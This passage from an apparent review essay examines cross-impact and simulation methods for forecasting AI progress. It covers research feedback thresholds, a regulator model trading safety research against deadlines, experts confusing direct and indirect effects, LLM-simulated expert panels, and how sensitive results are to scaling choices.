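The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity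 by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15 percent.

The present figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and they conclude that the loop is too weak at present, though it is probably getting stronger. The 9 percent is an average, so the latest points may have added more than the earlier ones.

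The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain per year but also list a published estimate of tenfold for the whole development process. Putting tenfold into their formula, with research effort still tripling, raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7 percent, so the present 9 percent would be enough. Using 2.5-fold, an estimate for the first stage of training at the largest scale, puts the threshold at 18 percent. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

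Elasticities can also change as progress continues. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, the total compute needed would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to cause growth spurts that fade. They also allow that AI could become very good at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at other work, which would accelerate research but not the economy.

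A larger version of their model includes the investment loop, in which capability raises output, which pays for more compute and data. The 15 percent threshold excludes this loop because they expect it to be slower. When the loop is included, progress accelerates by itself if the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of elasticities is above 1. The inverse method cannot show such runaway growth, because the analyst first shrinks the scores enough to rule it out.

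### Safety research under a regulator's rule

None of these three models has a variable for safety spending. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The regulator wants to keep two promises. One is a ceiling on the *hazard*, the monthly rate at which people could irreversibly lose control of AI. The other is a deadline: no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise take the lead.

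Capability grows with the square root of the compute spent on capability research, and faster as the developer's own models improve. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that protects every later model:

hazard = (danger of the current model + danger of advancing to the next) × e^(−safety knowledge).

Safety research has diminishing returns. At full speed it gets 5 percent of compute. Giving it all the compute, 20 times as much, makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast.

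The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan stresses that they are not estimates. At full speed, going from the automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Compute doubles every six months. The ceiling is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies.

These figures show how productive safety research has to be for the regulator to keep both promises:

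1. Without safety knowledge, the danger of the final model is 57 times the ceiling, so research must halve it 5.8 times.
2. With all compute on safety and the productivity Gan fitted to those judgements, the halvings take about 17 months.
3. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months.
4. If productivity is below 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 of the fitted value, no rule can keep both promises.

Gan's proposed plan needs a productivity of 0.69 to lower the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent. Under the plan, the developer spends the first year only on safety research and then follows the original path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs one-eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety.

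The simulation also shows that a pause can lower or raise total risk, depending on when it begins. A pause gives safety research more time but prolongs exposure to the current model. If the developer keeps its usual spending on safety and later resumes the same path, a pause that begins before about month 16 lowers the total risk, and a later one raises it. A matrix with only one cell for the effect of a pause on risk cannot record both signs.

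Under Gan's plan, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. Yet the developer's compute keeps doubling every six months, because compute growth in Gan's model does not depend on revenue. Gan checks part of this assumption in a version where danger comes only from the current model. In that version, the plan needs productivity 3.3 percent above the theoretical minimum, or 17 percent above it if compute does not grow. However, the check still assumes the 18-month schedule, and a developer with no income might be unable to keep to any schedule.

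### Does regulation respond to events?

Each of the four models treats some of the five factors as fixed or omits them.

| Factor | *GATE* | AI Futures Project | Cunningham and colleagues | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Responds to investment | Projected in advance | Responds to output in the larger model; outside the 15 percent threshold | Total projected in advance; the rule affects its division |
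| Data | Absent | Tied to algorithms | Responds to output in the larger model; outside the 15 percent threshold | Absent |
| Deployed capability | Responds | Responds | Responds | Responds |
| Safety spending | Absent | Absent | Absent | Follows from the rule |
| Regulation | Set by the user | No slowdown assumed | Absent | Chosen in advance |

None of these simulations includes legislators passing new rules in response to more capable AI. Gan's hazard ceiling comes closest. When stronger models raise the hazard to the ceiling, the developer has to slow down and move compute into safety research, which is a balancing loop. But the regulator sets the ceiling before the simulation begins, and no later event can tighten or repeal it.

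Three of the four loops in the five-factor matrix run from capability to regulation and back, so these models lack the links that could offset the loop between capability and compute. Outside their equations, Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and they think political barriers could stop a technically possible acceleration. Their 15 percent threshold and the AI Futures Project's dates describe what AI could do if governments and voters did not react. To predict what will happen, a forecaster has to add that reaction, and the two-year delay in the invented example shows that its timing matters as much as its strength.

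### Parameters nobody has measured

Critics of such simulations can point to weaknesses that the modellers themselves admit. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence on how much extra research effort a more capable model provides, although their conclusion depends on that number. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. The AI Futures Project relies on its members' guesses. The equations turn such guesses into dates and percentages that look more exact than a +2 in a matrix.

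The usual reply is that a matrix contains the same assumptions without stating them. This is true of the methods in the third view. Anyone who multiplies fixed scores along a chain assumes that each link stays equally strong however far the factors move. Leaving out the delay between capability and regulation also implicitly assigns it a value.

But the reply does not apply to every use of a matrix. The consistency test in cross-impact balance analysis needs no speeds or delays, because it gives no dates. A forecaster who only wants to know which combinations of policy and compute growth support one another gains little from a simulation and has to estimate many more uncertain numbers. To predict when something will happen or whether growth will accelerate, however, a forecaster needs the missing parameters, which a matrix of single scores does not contain.

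For those questions, the most useful results give a threshold for an unknown parameter. Cunningham and colleagues show, without knowing the return to capability, that 15 percent per point would be enough given their other figures. Gan likewise shows that the two promises are incompatible below 0.57 of the fitted productivity. Researchers can then try to measure the parameter and compare it with the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish for this purpose, such as how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. How quickly and how strongly legislators respond when AI becomes more capable is missing from all four models, and company records cannot supply it.

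## Can experts separate direct effects from indirect ones?

The inverse method and EXIT require scores that contain only direct effects, while conditional forecasts require answers that include all direct and indirect effects. An analyst who confuses the two gets a wrong result even if the experts understand the system perfectly.

Suppose strict regulation raises the chance of high safety spending from 40 to 80 percent. Compute growth slows with a probability of 20 percent if spending is high and 50 percent if it is low, and regulation has no other effect on it. The chance of a slowdown is then

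- with regulation, 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 26 percent;
- without regulation, 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 38 percent.

Regulation therefore lowers the chance of a slowdown by 12 percentage points, all of it through safety spending. If an expert gives this figure and the analyst enters it as a direct effect, the calculation adds the 12 points through spending (0.4 × 30) a second time, and the analyst reports a fall of 24 points.

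The opposite mistake can reverse the sign. Suppose slow permits also add 5 points to the chance of a slowdown, whatever developers spend on safety. Regulation then lowers the chance by 7 points overall. An expert who scores only direct effects, as instructed, enters +5. An analyst who treats this as a conditional forecast will report that regulation makes a slowdown more likely, although the expert believes it makes one less likely.

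Double counting grows quickly as chains get longer. If each factor in a chain affects only the next one, but experts enter overall effects in every cell, the calculation can pass through each intermediate factor or skip it. It therefore counts the first factor's effect on the last twice when there is one factor in between, four times when there are two, and eight times when there are three.

Overall effects are usable if the analyst knows that every cell contains one. In the first example, subtracting the path through spending from the expert's answer gives −12 − (−12) = 0, the correct direct effect. Problems arise when some cells contain direct effects and others contain overall effects, or when experts differ in which they enter. If half the panel enters 0 and half enters −12, the average is −6. Adding the path through spending then gives an overall effect of −18, which nobody on the panel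 believes.

Cross-impact balance analysis can also count an effect twice. In the three-descriptor example, suppose strict regulation has a direct score of −3 on fast compute and high safety spending has a score of +2. The sum is −1, so Fast-Strict-High fails the consistency test. But an expert who thinks strict rules also bring high spending might combine the two influences and enter −1 for regulation. The software then adds the +2 from safety spending again, which raises the sum to +1, and the scenario passes the test even though the expert's own beliefs rule it out.

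### What the methods tell their experts

Methods that calculate chains of effects usually require experts to score direct effects, but the wording largely leaves them to decide what "direct" means. For example, Jagiellonian University has an online form in the style of Godet's MICMAC for scoring how stakeholders influence one another. Raters see one pair at a time and score the "direct impact" from 0 to 3. The instructions explain the numbers but not the word "direct". A rater who sees only a ministry and a company on the screen may forget that the regulator between them is also on the list.

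*EXIT* (Panula-Ontto and Piirainen, 2018) also starts from a matrix of direct interactions. However, a positive score in EXIT means only that one hypothesis makes another more likely, which can also happen through a third hypothesis. Vester's scale, as described in the University of Sussex guide, has the same ambiguity. A score of 3 means that a weak change in one variable causes a strong change in another, and a score of 1 means that a strong change causes only a weak one. These definitions specify only the size of the resulting change, so an expert could reasonably count indirect effects as well as direct ones.

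The standard question in cross-impact balance analysis is more explicit. *Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis* (Stankov, Useche and colleagues, 2021) reproduces it for a study of health in Latin American cities. The expert imagines knowing only that car use is high, and judges whether the direct influence of car use makes this a hint that physical activity is low. But the word "hint" can lead experts to consider anything that tends to accompany heavy car use. Unsafe streets, for example, may make people drive more and walk less. Street safety is a separate factor in the study, so the expert has to exclude it from this judgment.

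Weimer-Jehle limits the question because nobody can keep a large network in mind, which is much the same reason Panula-Ontto gives. He cites psychological research suggesting that people can reliably handle only about seven interacting elements at once, and perhaps fewer. A matrix of ten factors typically has about 45 links that matter, half of those possible. This is a strong argument against asking people to trace the whole network, but it doesn't show that they can ignore the network when they judge a single pair, because they first have to work out which effects are direct and which pass through other factors.

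Stankov and colleagues try to make it easier for experts to separate direct effects from indirect ones. Their study has 11 factors and therefore 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, an interviewer first asks whether one factor directly influences the other. The interviewer also asks experts who know causal-loop diagrams whether they could draw an arrow straight from the first factor to the second. If not, the interviewer enters zeros and moves on. If so, the expert picks the graph that best matches the relationship, and the interviewer restates its meaning in words.

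Each graph covers both the high and the low state of the first factor, so experts are less likely to score one state and fill in the other as its mirror image. Experts also explain their choices aloud, so the interviewer can notice when they include an effect that passes through another factor. Stankov and colleagues piloted the materials on three researchers familiar with systems thinking, and then on three more people to check the translations. The pilots tested whether the questions were clear but didn't check if the answers left out indirect effects.

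### "Direct" depends on the list of factors

An effect is indirect only if the variable it acts through is in the matrix, so experts have to keep the whole list of variables in mind when they score a pair. In the health study, taxes on processed food have no direct effect on chronic disease if they act only by changing what people eat. If the researchers removed food consumption from the list, the same effect would count as direct.

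The same happens with safety spending and compute, which the five-factor matrix links only through deployed capability. Without capability in the matrix, no listed factor connects them, so the link needs its own score, as in the three-descriptor example.

Deleting capability from the matrix turns four other zeros into direct effects: data on compute, data on regulation, compute on regulation, and safety spending on regulation. It also turns the loop between compute and capability into an effect of compute on itself. A cross-impact matrix normally leaves the diagonal blank, so the smaller matrix has nowhere to record its strongest reinforcing loop.

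The new scores may not fit the scale either. With the scaling factor of 0.2 from the third view, the path from safety spending through capability to compute is worth 0.2² × 1 × 2 = 0.08, while a score of +1 is worth 0.2. The correct new score is therefore +0.4. An expert limited to whole numbers has to enter 0, which removes the effect, or +1, which makes it two and a half times as large as it should be.

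A panel that adds a factor halfway through a workshop therefore needs to revisit every cell where the row factor influences the new factor and the new factor influences the column factor.

A more precise question would be, "If every other factor on this list stayed the same, would a change in this one still affect that one?" In the first example, regulation would make no difference to compute once safety spending was fixed, so its direct effect is zero. The question works less well when factors interact. If slow permits delayed only developers that spend little on safety, the direct effect of regulation would depend on the level of spending the expert assumed, and no single number would be correct.

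### Finding out whether experts follow the rule

No published study seems to have tested whether experts exclude indirect effects when a cross-impact method requires it. The usual checks on expert judgement would not show whether they do, because two raters who both enter overall effects can agree perfectly, and a rater who misunderstands the question can give the same wrong answer a month later.

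Researchers could test this better by asking one group of experts about regulation, safety spending and compute, and another about regulation and compute alone. If everyone held the beliefs in the first example, the direct effect of regulation on the chance of a slowdown should be 0 in the first group and −12 points in the second. If both groups answered −12, they would be reporting overall effects. Weimer-Jehle compares the scenarios from an example matrix with and without an intermediary descriptor, but this recalculation cannot show how experts would have answered if given a different list.

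The number of zeros in existing matrices gives a rough clue to whether experts leave out indirect effects. The five-factor matrix has 12 zeros among its 20 cells, yet the inverse method gives a non-zero total effect for every pair. Experts who entered total effects would therefore leave few zeros. Weimer-Jehle estimates that about half of the possible links matter, which suggests that experts do leave out some indirect effects. But this evidence is weak, since experts may have entered zero for total effects they thought were small.

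Analysts can also look for cells where an effect might be counted twice, which requires a non-zero score and another route through the matrix between the same two factors. In the five-factor matrix, only two of the eight scores meet both conditions. Capability affects compute directly and through regulation, while regulation affects compute directly and through two longer routes that pass through capability. The analyst could ask the experts what they had in mind when scoring those two cells, without repeating the whole exercise.

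### Scores from published studies and crowds

Researchers can take direct effects from statistics instead of asking experts about them. Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026), in *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, did this for renewable energy adoption. They narrowed 306 search results to 81 articles that report path coefficients. A *path coefficient* estimates how much one factor changes with another while the other factors in the study stay constant.

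When the entries in a cross-impact matrix come from different studies, "direct" doesn't mean the same thing in each entry, because each study holds different factors constant. Suppose one study finds that government support increases adoption but doesn't measure public awareness. Its coefficient then includes any effect that support has through awareness. If other studies supply the links from support to awareness and from awareness to adoption, the combined matrix contains that effect twice.

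When several articles report the same link, Thompson and colleagues use the largest coefficient. If the direct and indirect effects have the same sign, this rule favours studies that left out an intermediate factor. ADVIAN then calculates indirect effects from the combined matrix to identify the most important factors. Thompson and colleagues also note that a missing link may only mean that none of the selected articles reported it. A zero in such a matrix is therefore not a judgement of no direct effect.

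Their second step is less vulnerable to confusion between direct and indirect effects. After shortening the list of factors, they post a survey on the social network X and ask experts who follow the link to score the remaining factors from scratch. These respondents can correctly treat an effect through a deleted factor as direct. A large group also reduces the influence of one person's errors, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding of "direct" that most respondents share.

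The Cascade Institute lists literature reviews, expert consultations and "experienced estimations" as possible sources for a matrix. Combining them carries the same risk, because one cell may contain a published estimate of an overall effect while another contains an expert's score for a direct effect.

### Language models as the panel

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which has not been peer reviewed, replaces the experts with a single language model. Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulates five specialists on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the international context. The simulated specialists first agree on 15 descriptors with three states each. They then discuss how each state affects the states of every other descriptor, and agree on a score and a confidence level from 1 to 5.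 This requires 1,890 scores, nine for each of the 210 ordered pairs of descriptors.

The simulated experts have instructions to argue, record dissent and avoid agreeing too quickly. But one model plays all five, so their agreement is not independent evidence that a score is right. The paper suggests using different models instead, which would help only if the models did not make the same errors.

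The share of 10,000 simulated paths on course for net-zero emissions rose towards 2050. A second simulated panel, of ten stakeholders, then chose a path with little hydrogen and no tightening of policy until 2045. The panel's instructions favoured paths that reach net zero, so its choice is not evidence that such a path is likely. These results are also little help in judging the quality of the scores, and the paper does not compare the scores with those from a human panel.

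The paper also does not report a rule limiting scores to direct effects, or a check for double counting among them. The panel lists some "mediated pathways", but the paper describes these as information for reporting. The simulated experts guard against double counting only later, when they turn the chosen path into numbers. They then make the cost of capital depend only on the availability of investment, so that other factors do not affect it a second time.

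At least one group of scores looks vulnerable to double counting. The panel treats the decarbonisation outcome as "a proxy for deployment and learning" when it scores the effect on technology costs, so net-zero emissions support low costs. But renewables deployment is a separate descriptor, and if it also has a score on technology costs, the consistency test adds its influence twice. The proxy also raises a causal problem, because deployment lowers both emissions and costs, while low emissions do not themselves make solar panels cheaper.

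The confidence levels do not correct for a panel entering an overall effect where the method needs a direct one. In the simulations, the software draws each score at random around the panel's estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the highest confidence and 1.5 for the lowest, so the draws would be centred on the wrong number. The risk is greater in the third view, where Ross and colleagues calculate total effects from the scores of a simulated panel, because any indirect effects already in those scores would be counted again.

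A simulated panel makes the missing tests much easier to run, because repeating the exercise takes little more than computing time. Researchers could repeat the scoring with renewables deployment removed and see whether the right cells change. They could also ask for direct effects in one session and overall effects in another, then check whether the direct scores and the paths between them add up to the overall answers. Readers can already search the published transcripts for scores whose reasoning runs through another descriptor. Passing these tests would show that a model can apply the distinction consistently, but researchers would still have to test human experts separately.

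## How far do the results depend on the scale and on single cells?

Even if every expert scores only direct effects, the total effects also depend on how the analyst converts labels such as "medium" into numbers and what scaling factor they choose. An error in one cell affects every chain that passes through it.

### The choice of scaling factor

For the five-factor matrix, the scaling factor must be below about 0.35, but the experts' answers give no basis for choosing a particular value below that limit. The table shows four rules applied to the same scores.

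| Rule | Scaling factor | Total effect of regulation on compute, relative to the direct effect | Total effect of regulation on capability, relative to its total effect on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEMATEL's division by the largest sum | 0.167 | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| Value in the earlier examples | 0.200 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| Spectral radius of 0.9 after scaling | 0.316 | 1.70 | 0.95 |
| Spectral radius of 0.99 after scaling | 0.348 | 1.90 | 1.04 |

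Feedback adds 16 percent to the direct effect of regulation on compute under the first rule and 90 percent under the last. Regulation lowers compute more than capability if the scaling factor is below one-third, and less if it is above.

Even the upper limit is open to interpretation. At a factor of 0.5, the chain sum is no longer finite, but the inverse formula still gives a total effect four times the direct one. A system that followed the equations of Ross and colleagues would settle at that value, because for this matrix those equations remain stable up to a factor of about 0.70.

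In their energy study, Ross and colleagues tested 50 target values for the spectral radius, from 0.50 to 0.99. The same scenario had the strongest total effects at every value, and the same transition between scenarios was the hardest. The effects grew steeply as the target approached 1, so Ross and colleagues advise reading the results as relative. But the last column of the table shows that the relative size of two effects can also depend on the scale, and a test that ranks whole scenarios would not detect this.

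They also report that no diagonal entry changes sign between 0.50 and 0.99, which would include the −0.39 for energy security pressure. This claim needs checking, because a negative entry requires the other descriptors to be unstable on their own. At a target of 0.50, removing a single descriptor would have to more than double the spectral radius. The published plots for this test show four summary measures but not the diagonal entries.

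In EXIT, the largest score the scale allows determines the scaling factor, although this maximum looks like part of the questionnaire. If the analyst raises it from 4 to 5 without changing the scores, each additional link in a chain reduces the chain's effect by a further fifth relative to the direct effect.

The analyst could settle the scale by asking the experts how large the total effect of regulation on compute is relative to the direct effect. If they answered 1.4 times, the scaling factor would have to be about 0.25. The analyst would then rely on one overall judgement of the kind that the third view tries to avoid.

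### Arithmetic on ranks

The scores from 1 to 3 only rank influences, so an analyst could use 1, 3 and 4 instead, or 1, 3 and 9, and keep the experts' ranking.

Even the ranking by direct scores alone depends on the scale. With a scale of 1, 2 and 3, capability and regulation tie for the highest row total at 4, and compute has 3. With a scale of 1, 3 and 9, compute comes first with 9, ahead of capability with 6 and regulation with 5.

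The effect of regulation on capability happens to avoid this problem. Its path through data is weak times medium and negative, and its path through safety spending is medium times weak and positive, so the two cancel whatever numbers are used. That leaves the negative path through compute. But if the experts had rated the effect of safety spending on capability as medium instead of weak, the three paths would sum to −3 − 2 + 4 = −1 with the usual numbers, and to −4 − 3 + 9 = +2 with 1, 3 and 4. The same ratings would give opposite signs depending on the numbers chosen.

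Experts on different subjects may also use the scale differently. Suppose the expert who scores influences on safety spending gives numbers three times as large as everyone else's. In the five-factor matrix, the score for regulation's influence on safety spending rises from +2 to +6, and at a scaling factor of 0.2, the total effect of regulation on capability changes from −0.149 to +0.054. The consistent scenarios in cross-impact balance analysis would not change, since Weimer-Jehle proved that they stay the same even when each descriptor has its own multiplier.

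Ross and colleagues do not test other spacings. They argue that a new spacing could change which scenarios are consistent, leaving no fixed starting point for the comparison. But an analyst could still keep one scenario, change the spacing of its scores and recalculate the totals. If the new spacing made that scenario inconsistent, readers would want to know that too.

### Changing one score

Changing one direct score alters one cell of the original matrix and its row and column totals. In the computed matrix, changing the effect of safety spending on capability alters all 25 entries, because every factor affects safety spending, directly or through other factors, and capability likewise affects every factor. The table shows how changing each of several scores alone alters the effect of regulation on capability, with the scaling factor at 0.2.

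| Change | Direct score | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.149 |
| Safety spending on capability: +1 to +2 | 0 | −0.052 |
| Safety spending on capability: +1 to +3 | 0 | +0.054 |
| Regulation on compute: −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulation on compute: −1 to −2 | 0 | −0.280 |
| Regulation on capability: 0 to −1 | −1 | −0.360 |

The sign of regulation's effect on capability changes when the effect of safety spending on capability passes 2.5, whatever the scaling factor. Two experts who agree on the other seven non-zero scores could therefore disagree about whether regulation raises or lowers capability. One might think that safer systems sell slightly better, while the other thinks that businesses will hardly buy unsafe systems at all.

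The direct score stays at 0 in the first five rows, but a forecaster can't learn from it how regulation affects capability. In the last row, changing this score from 0 to −1 more than doubles the total, so a zero can matter more than any other score. A weak direct effect of −1 is plausible if regulators sometimes forbid the release of a model. Experts tend to discuss the links they have drawn, so an analyst should also ask about the empty cells between the factors that matter most to the question.

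The paper on EXIT accidentally shows how one wrong cell can reverse the sign of an effect. To illustrate the method, Panula-Ontto traces a chain from the price of electricity to subsidies, then to nuclear power, then to wind and solar power. The last link should be −1.6, according to both the matrix and the previous line of the same table, but the calculation uses +3.9, which is the effect of subsidies on wind and solar power. This gives the chain a value of +0.098 instead of −0.040. The error may affect only the illustration, but the accompanying text explains why the result is positive, so a plausible explanation is weak protection against a wrong entry.

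The energy study has a similar case, in which a whole descriptor changes. Its two fossil-fuel scenarios differ only in whether conflict over land use is low or medium, which replaces up to 28 of the 210 scores in the calculation. The entry for the effect of fossil price pressure on itself then moves from +0.161 to −0.085, so a sustained push on prices raises them in one scenario and lowers them in the other. In the net-zero scenario the same entry is 0.003, too close to zero for its sign to be reliable.

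### What random noise tests

To test how errors in the scores would affect the results, Ross and colleagues recalculated them 10,000 times. In each run they added a separate random error, with a standard deviation of half a point, to each of the 210 scores, including the zeros, and then rescaled the matrix to a spectral radius of 0.9. Each descriptor's response over time changed little, and the reversal in energy security pressure remained.

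They also varied the size of the errors for one transition, from the net-zero scenario to an intermediate one. Even when the errors had a standard deviation of a full point, the average difficulty stayed within 0.1 percent of the original 4.22, and the middle half of the runs spanned only 4.1 percent of the average.

These results are good evidence that small, unrelated errors do not matter much for the measures tested. They are much weaker evidence against other kinds of error:

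- **Wrong signs.** A score of −1 becomes positive in only about 2 percent of draws, and a score of −2 almost never does.
- **Missing links.** The noise gives every empty cell a small value, but a missing link of strength 2 would be a draw four standard deviations from zero.
- **Shared bias.** Separate errors partly cancel. On their own, they form a matrix with a spectral radius of roughly 1.9, compared with 10.3 to 17.1 for the original scores. If the panel overrated every influence by the same half point, the errors would have a spectral radius of 7.
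- **Wrong scale.** Rescaling each run removes any error that multiplies all the scores by the same number.
- **A different scenario.** The noise enters after the analyst has chosen the consistent scenario, so the test does not check whether that scenario would survive the errors.

Ross and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a transition depends more on which descriptors are linked, and with what sign, than on the exact scores. If so, the errors most worth testing are wrong signs and missing links, which half-point noise rarely produces. They also note that the stability check rejected none of the 10,000 runs, but it would have passed any matrix, because rescaling to 0.9 guarantees stability.

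Noise can also change some results while barely affecting others. In the five-factor matrix, half-point errors in the eight non-zero scores would make the effect of regulation on capability positive in about 9 percent of runs. Adding the same noise to the empty cells raises this to roughly one run in five at a scaling factor of 0.2. The effect is fragile because larger positive and negative paths mostly cancel, leaving a small remainder. Analysts should therefore report how often the sign changes for each pair that matters to a decision, since an average over the whole matrix can hide such cases.

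In the energy study, Ross and colleagues separately tested whether it matters which scenario supplies the scores. Moving from the second fossil-fuel scenario to net zero had a difficulty of 9.25, and moving back had a difficulty of 9.53. When they split each transition into two steps through an intermediate scenario, with new scores for the second step, the difficulties became 10.88 and 10.28. This reversed which direction was harder, and they warn against reading much into such small differences. Their broad grouping of transitions into easy, intermediate and hard did not change.

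### How much rankings change

Panula-Ontto compares direct and total influence twice for the Finnish electricity system. The first comparison has seven hypotheses and the second has ten, with scores averaged over 16 experts. The table ranks each hypothesis by the sum of its effects on the others, ignoring signs.

| Hypothesis | Seven: direct | Seven: total | Ten: direct | Ten: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
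| Higher electricity price | 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Higher wind and solar subsidies | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| More wind and solar power | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| New nuclear plants | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| More electricity storage | 5 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Demand more responsive to price | 6 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| More transmission capacity | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Higher consumption | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Larger swings in consumption | – | – | 5 | 4 |
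| Larger swings in price | – | – | 6 | 5 |

In the smaller model, all seven hypotheses change rank, but only because price falls from first to last and each of the others moves up one place. In the larger model, eight of the ten change rank, and most move by only one or two places. In both models, subsidies have more influence than price once the calculation includes indirect effects, which is the finding that would matter most to a government.

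The effects of one hypothesis on another change more than the rankings suggest. In the smaller model, the indirect effects together outweigh the direct one for 19 of the 42 pairs. Panula-Ontto counts ten pairs with almost no direct effect but a clear total effect. Subsidies, for example, barely affect the electricity price directly, but their total effect holds it down. He counts only two effects that clearly reverse sign, both on transmission capacity.

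The rankings also depend on which hypotheses the model includes. The two models have the same printed scores for the 42 pairs they share, but ranked only by its effects on the seven shared hypotheses, storage falls from fourth in the smaller model to last in the larger one. The three extra hypotheses open new routes between the original seven. Different scaling may also contribute, since the larger study describes its printed scores as normalised.

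A change in rank shows that the calculation makes a difference, but not that the new ranking is more accurate. The fall in price's influence deserves some confidence because it appears in both models, although both rely on the same experts.

### Repeated loops and missing time

No chain in EXIT visits a hypothesis twice, so loops cannot explain these changes in rank. MICMAC does include chains with loops, and these can strongly affect its rankings. With five factors, a chain can have at most four links before it repeats a factor, or five if it ends where it began. The ranking of the five-factor matrix settles only at the sixth power, which covers chains of six links. The final ranking therefore comes entirely from chains that go round at least one loop.

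Panula-Ontto objects that loops make the number of chains infinite, so there is no natural place to stop. According to Panula-Ontto, Godet says in some places that the order often settles after four or five rounds, and in another that it takes seven or eight. In the five-factor matrix, data ranks above regulation if the analyst stops at the fifth power, but below it if the analyst stops at the fourth or sixth.

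Matrix powers also ignore time. If money from capability takes two years to become new compute and better models, a five-year forecast covers only two rounds of that loop, but the inverse method counts all of them. How much this matters depends on the scaling factor. The first two rounds bring the effect of regulation on compute to 99 percent of its final value at a factor of 0.2, and to 93 percent at 0.316.

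Researchers who keep the loops argue that, for quantities such as compute and capability, going round a loop twice reflects a real process, because this year's revenue pays for next year's chips. Others have changed the method. Balouli lists MICMAC-T, which represents delays, and fuzzy versions that accept verbal judgements instead of exact numbers.

Ross and colleagues offer a more direct reply to the objection about time, because their equations can stop at any horizon. One unit of time in these equations is how long a factor would take, on its own, to cover about 63 percent of the distance to its resting level. The equations imply that each chain reaches the following share of its long-run effect:

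| Time since the push began | Direct link | Two-step chain | Three-step chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| 5 units | 96% | 88% | 73% |

The energy study shows the same pattern. In one fossil-fuel scenario, strong direct links dominate after one unit of time, and the network of effects is much denser after five. This partly answers the objection, although every factor still has the same basic speed.

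### When direct scores are enough

The direct matrix can be used alone when the forecast covers a short period. At a scaling factor of 0.2, feedback adds less than 2 percent to the effect of regulation on compute after one unit of time, about 17 percent after five, and 24 percent in the long run. A forecaster estimating a new permit rule's effect on data-centre building in its first few months can therefore use the direct score and ignore the chains.

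Indirect effects are also limited when the links are weak, and the analyst can calculate the limit without inverting the matrix. The analyst adds up the scaled scores in each row, ignoring signs, and takes the largest total, r. If r is below 1, the indirect effects of any one factor add up to at most r² / (1 − r). When r is 0.2, this limit is 0.05, a quarter of the largest direct total. In the five-factor matrix, r is 0.8 and the limit is 3.2, which is too high to rule out much.

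The number of loops matters because each loop can amplify or weaken every effect that reaches it. Data raises capability by 0.4 directly and by 0.495 in total, and the whole difference comes from feedback. Without loops, the direct score for this pair would equal the total effect, since data has no other route to capability. The direct score for regulation and capability would still be wrong, because it is zero even though three separate paths carry the effect. For that pair, the forecaster needs to calculate the total effect and should publish the 2.5 threshold for safety spending with the result.

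## What is known about the links among compute, data, safety spending and regulation

In the five-factor matrix, regulation lowers capability unless the score for safety spending's effect on capability exceeds 2.5. To judge whether a score that high, or any other score in the matrix, is plausible, a forecaster has to look at how AI companies and governments behave. Forecasters can measure some of the links directly from company accounts. Most of the evidence on safety spending and regulation comes from game-theoretic models of what self-interested players would do under assumed rules. In one experiment, volunteers also took part in a simulated AI race.

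### Compute, data and capability

The effect of compute on capability has the best support. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, draw on experiments from 2017 to 2021 in which the performance of neural networks followed a power law:

performance = B × compute^β.

B and β are constants. If β is 0.5, the value in one of their examples, quadrupling compute doubles performance at any scale. A fixed score such as +3 cannot express this, because it implies that every extra unit of compute adds the same amount of performance. With B equal to 1, three extra units raise performance by 1 if the developer starts with one unit, but by only 0.15 if it starts with 100. The experiments predate today's largest models, and they measured performance on tests, not usefulness to customers.

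Data also matters, but its effect depends on compute. Jensen and colleagues cite Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who found that adding compute without adding data is inefficient. The scores of +3 for compute and +2 for data therefore cannot both hold everywhere, because the compute score should be lower when data is scarce.

Developers can partly make up for a shortage of human-written training data by having AI models generate more. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, lists generated data among the ways to make a model safer, along with human labelling and tests by people who try to provoke bad behaviour. Tsoy assumes that data from a model's provider transfers only partly to each customer's task, so n of the provider's examples are as useful as n^ρ of the customer's own, with ρ below 1. If ρ were 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples would be as useful as 100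 of the customer's. Nobody has measured ρ for this purpose, and it concerns safety training, so it does not show how far synthetic data can replace human writing in training for capability.

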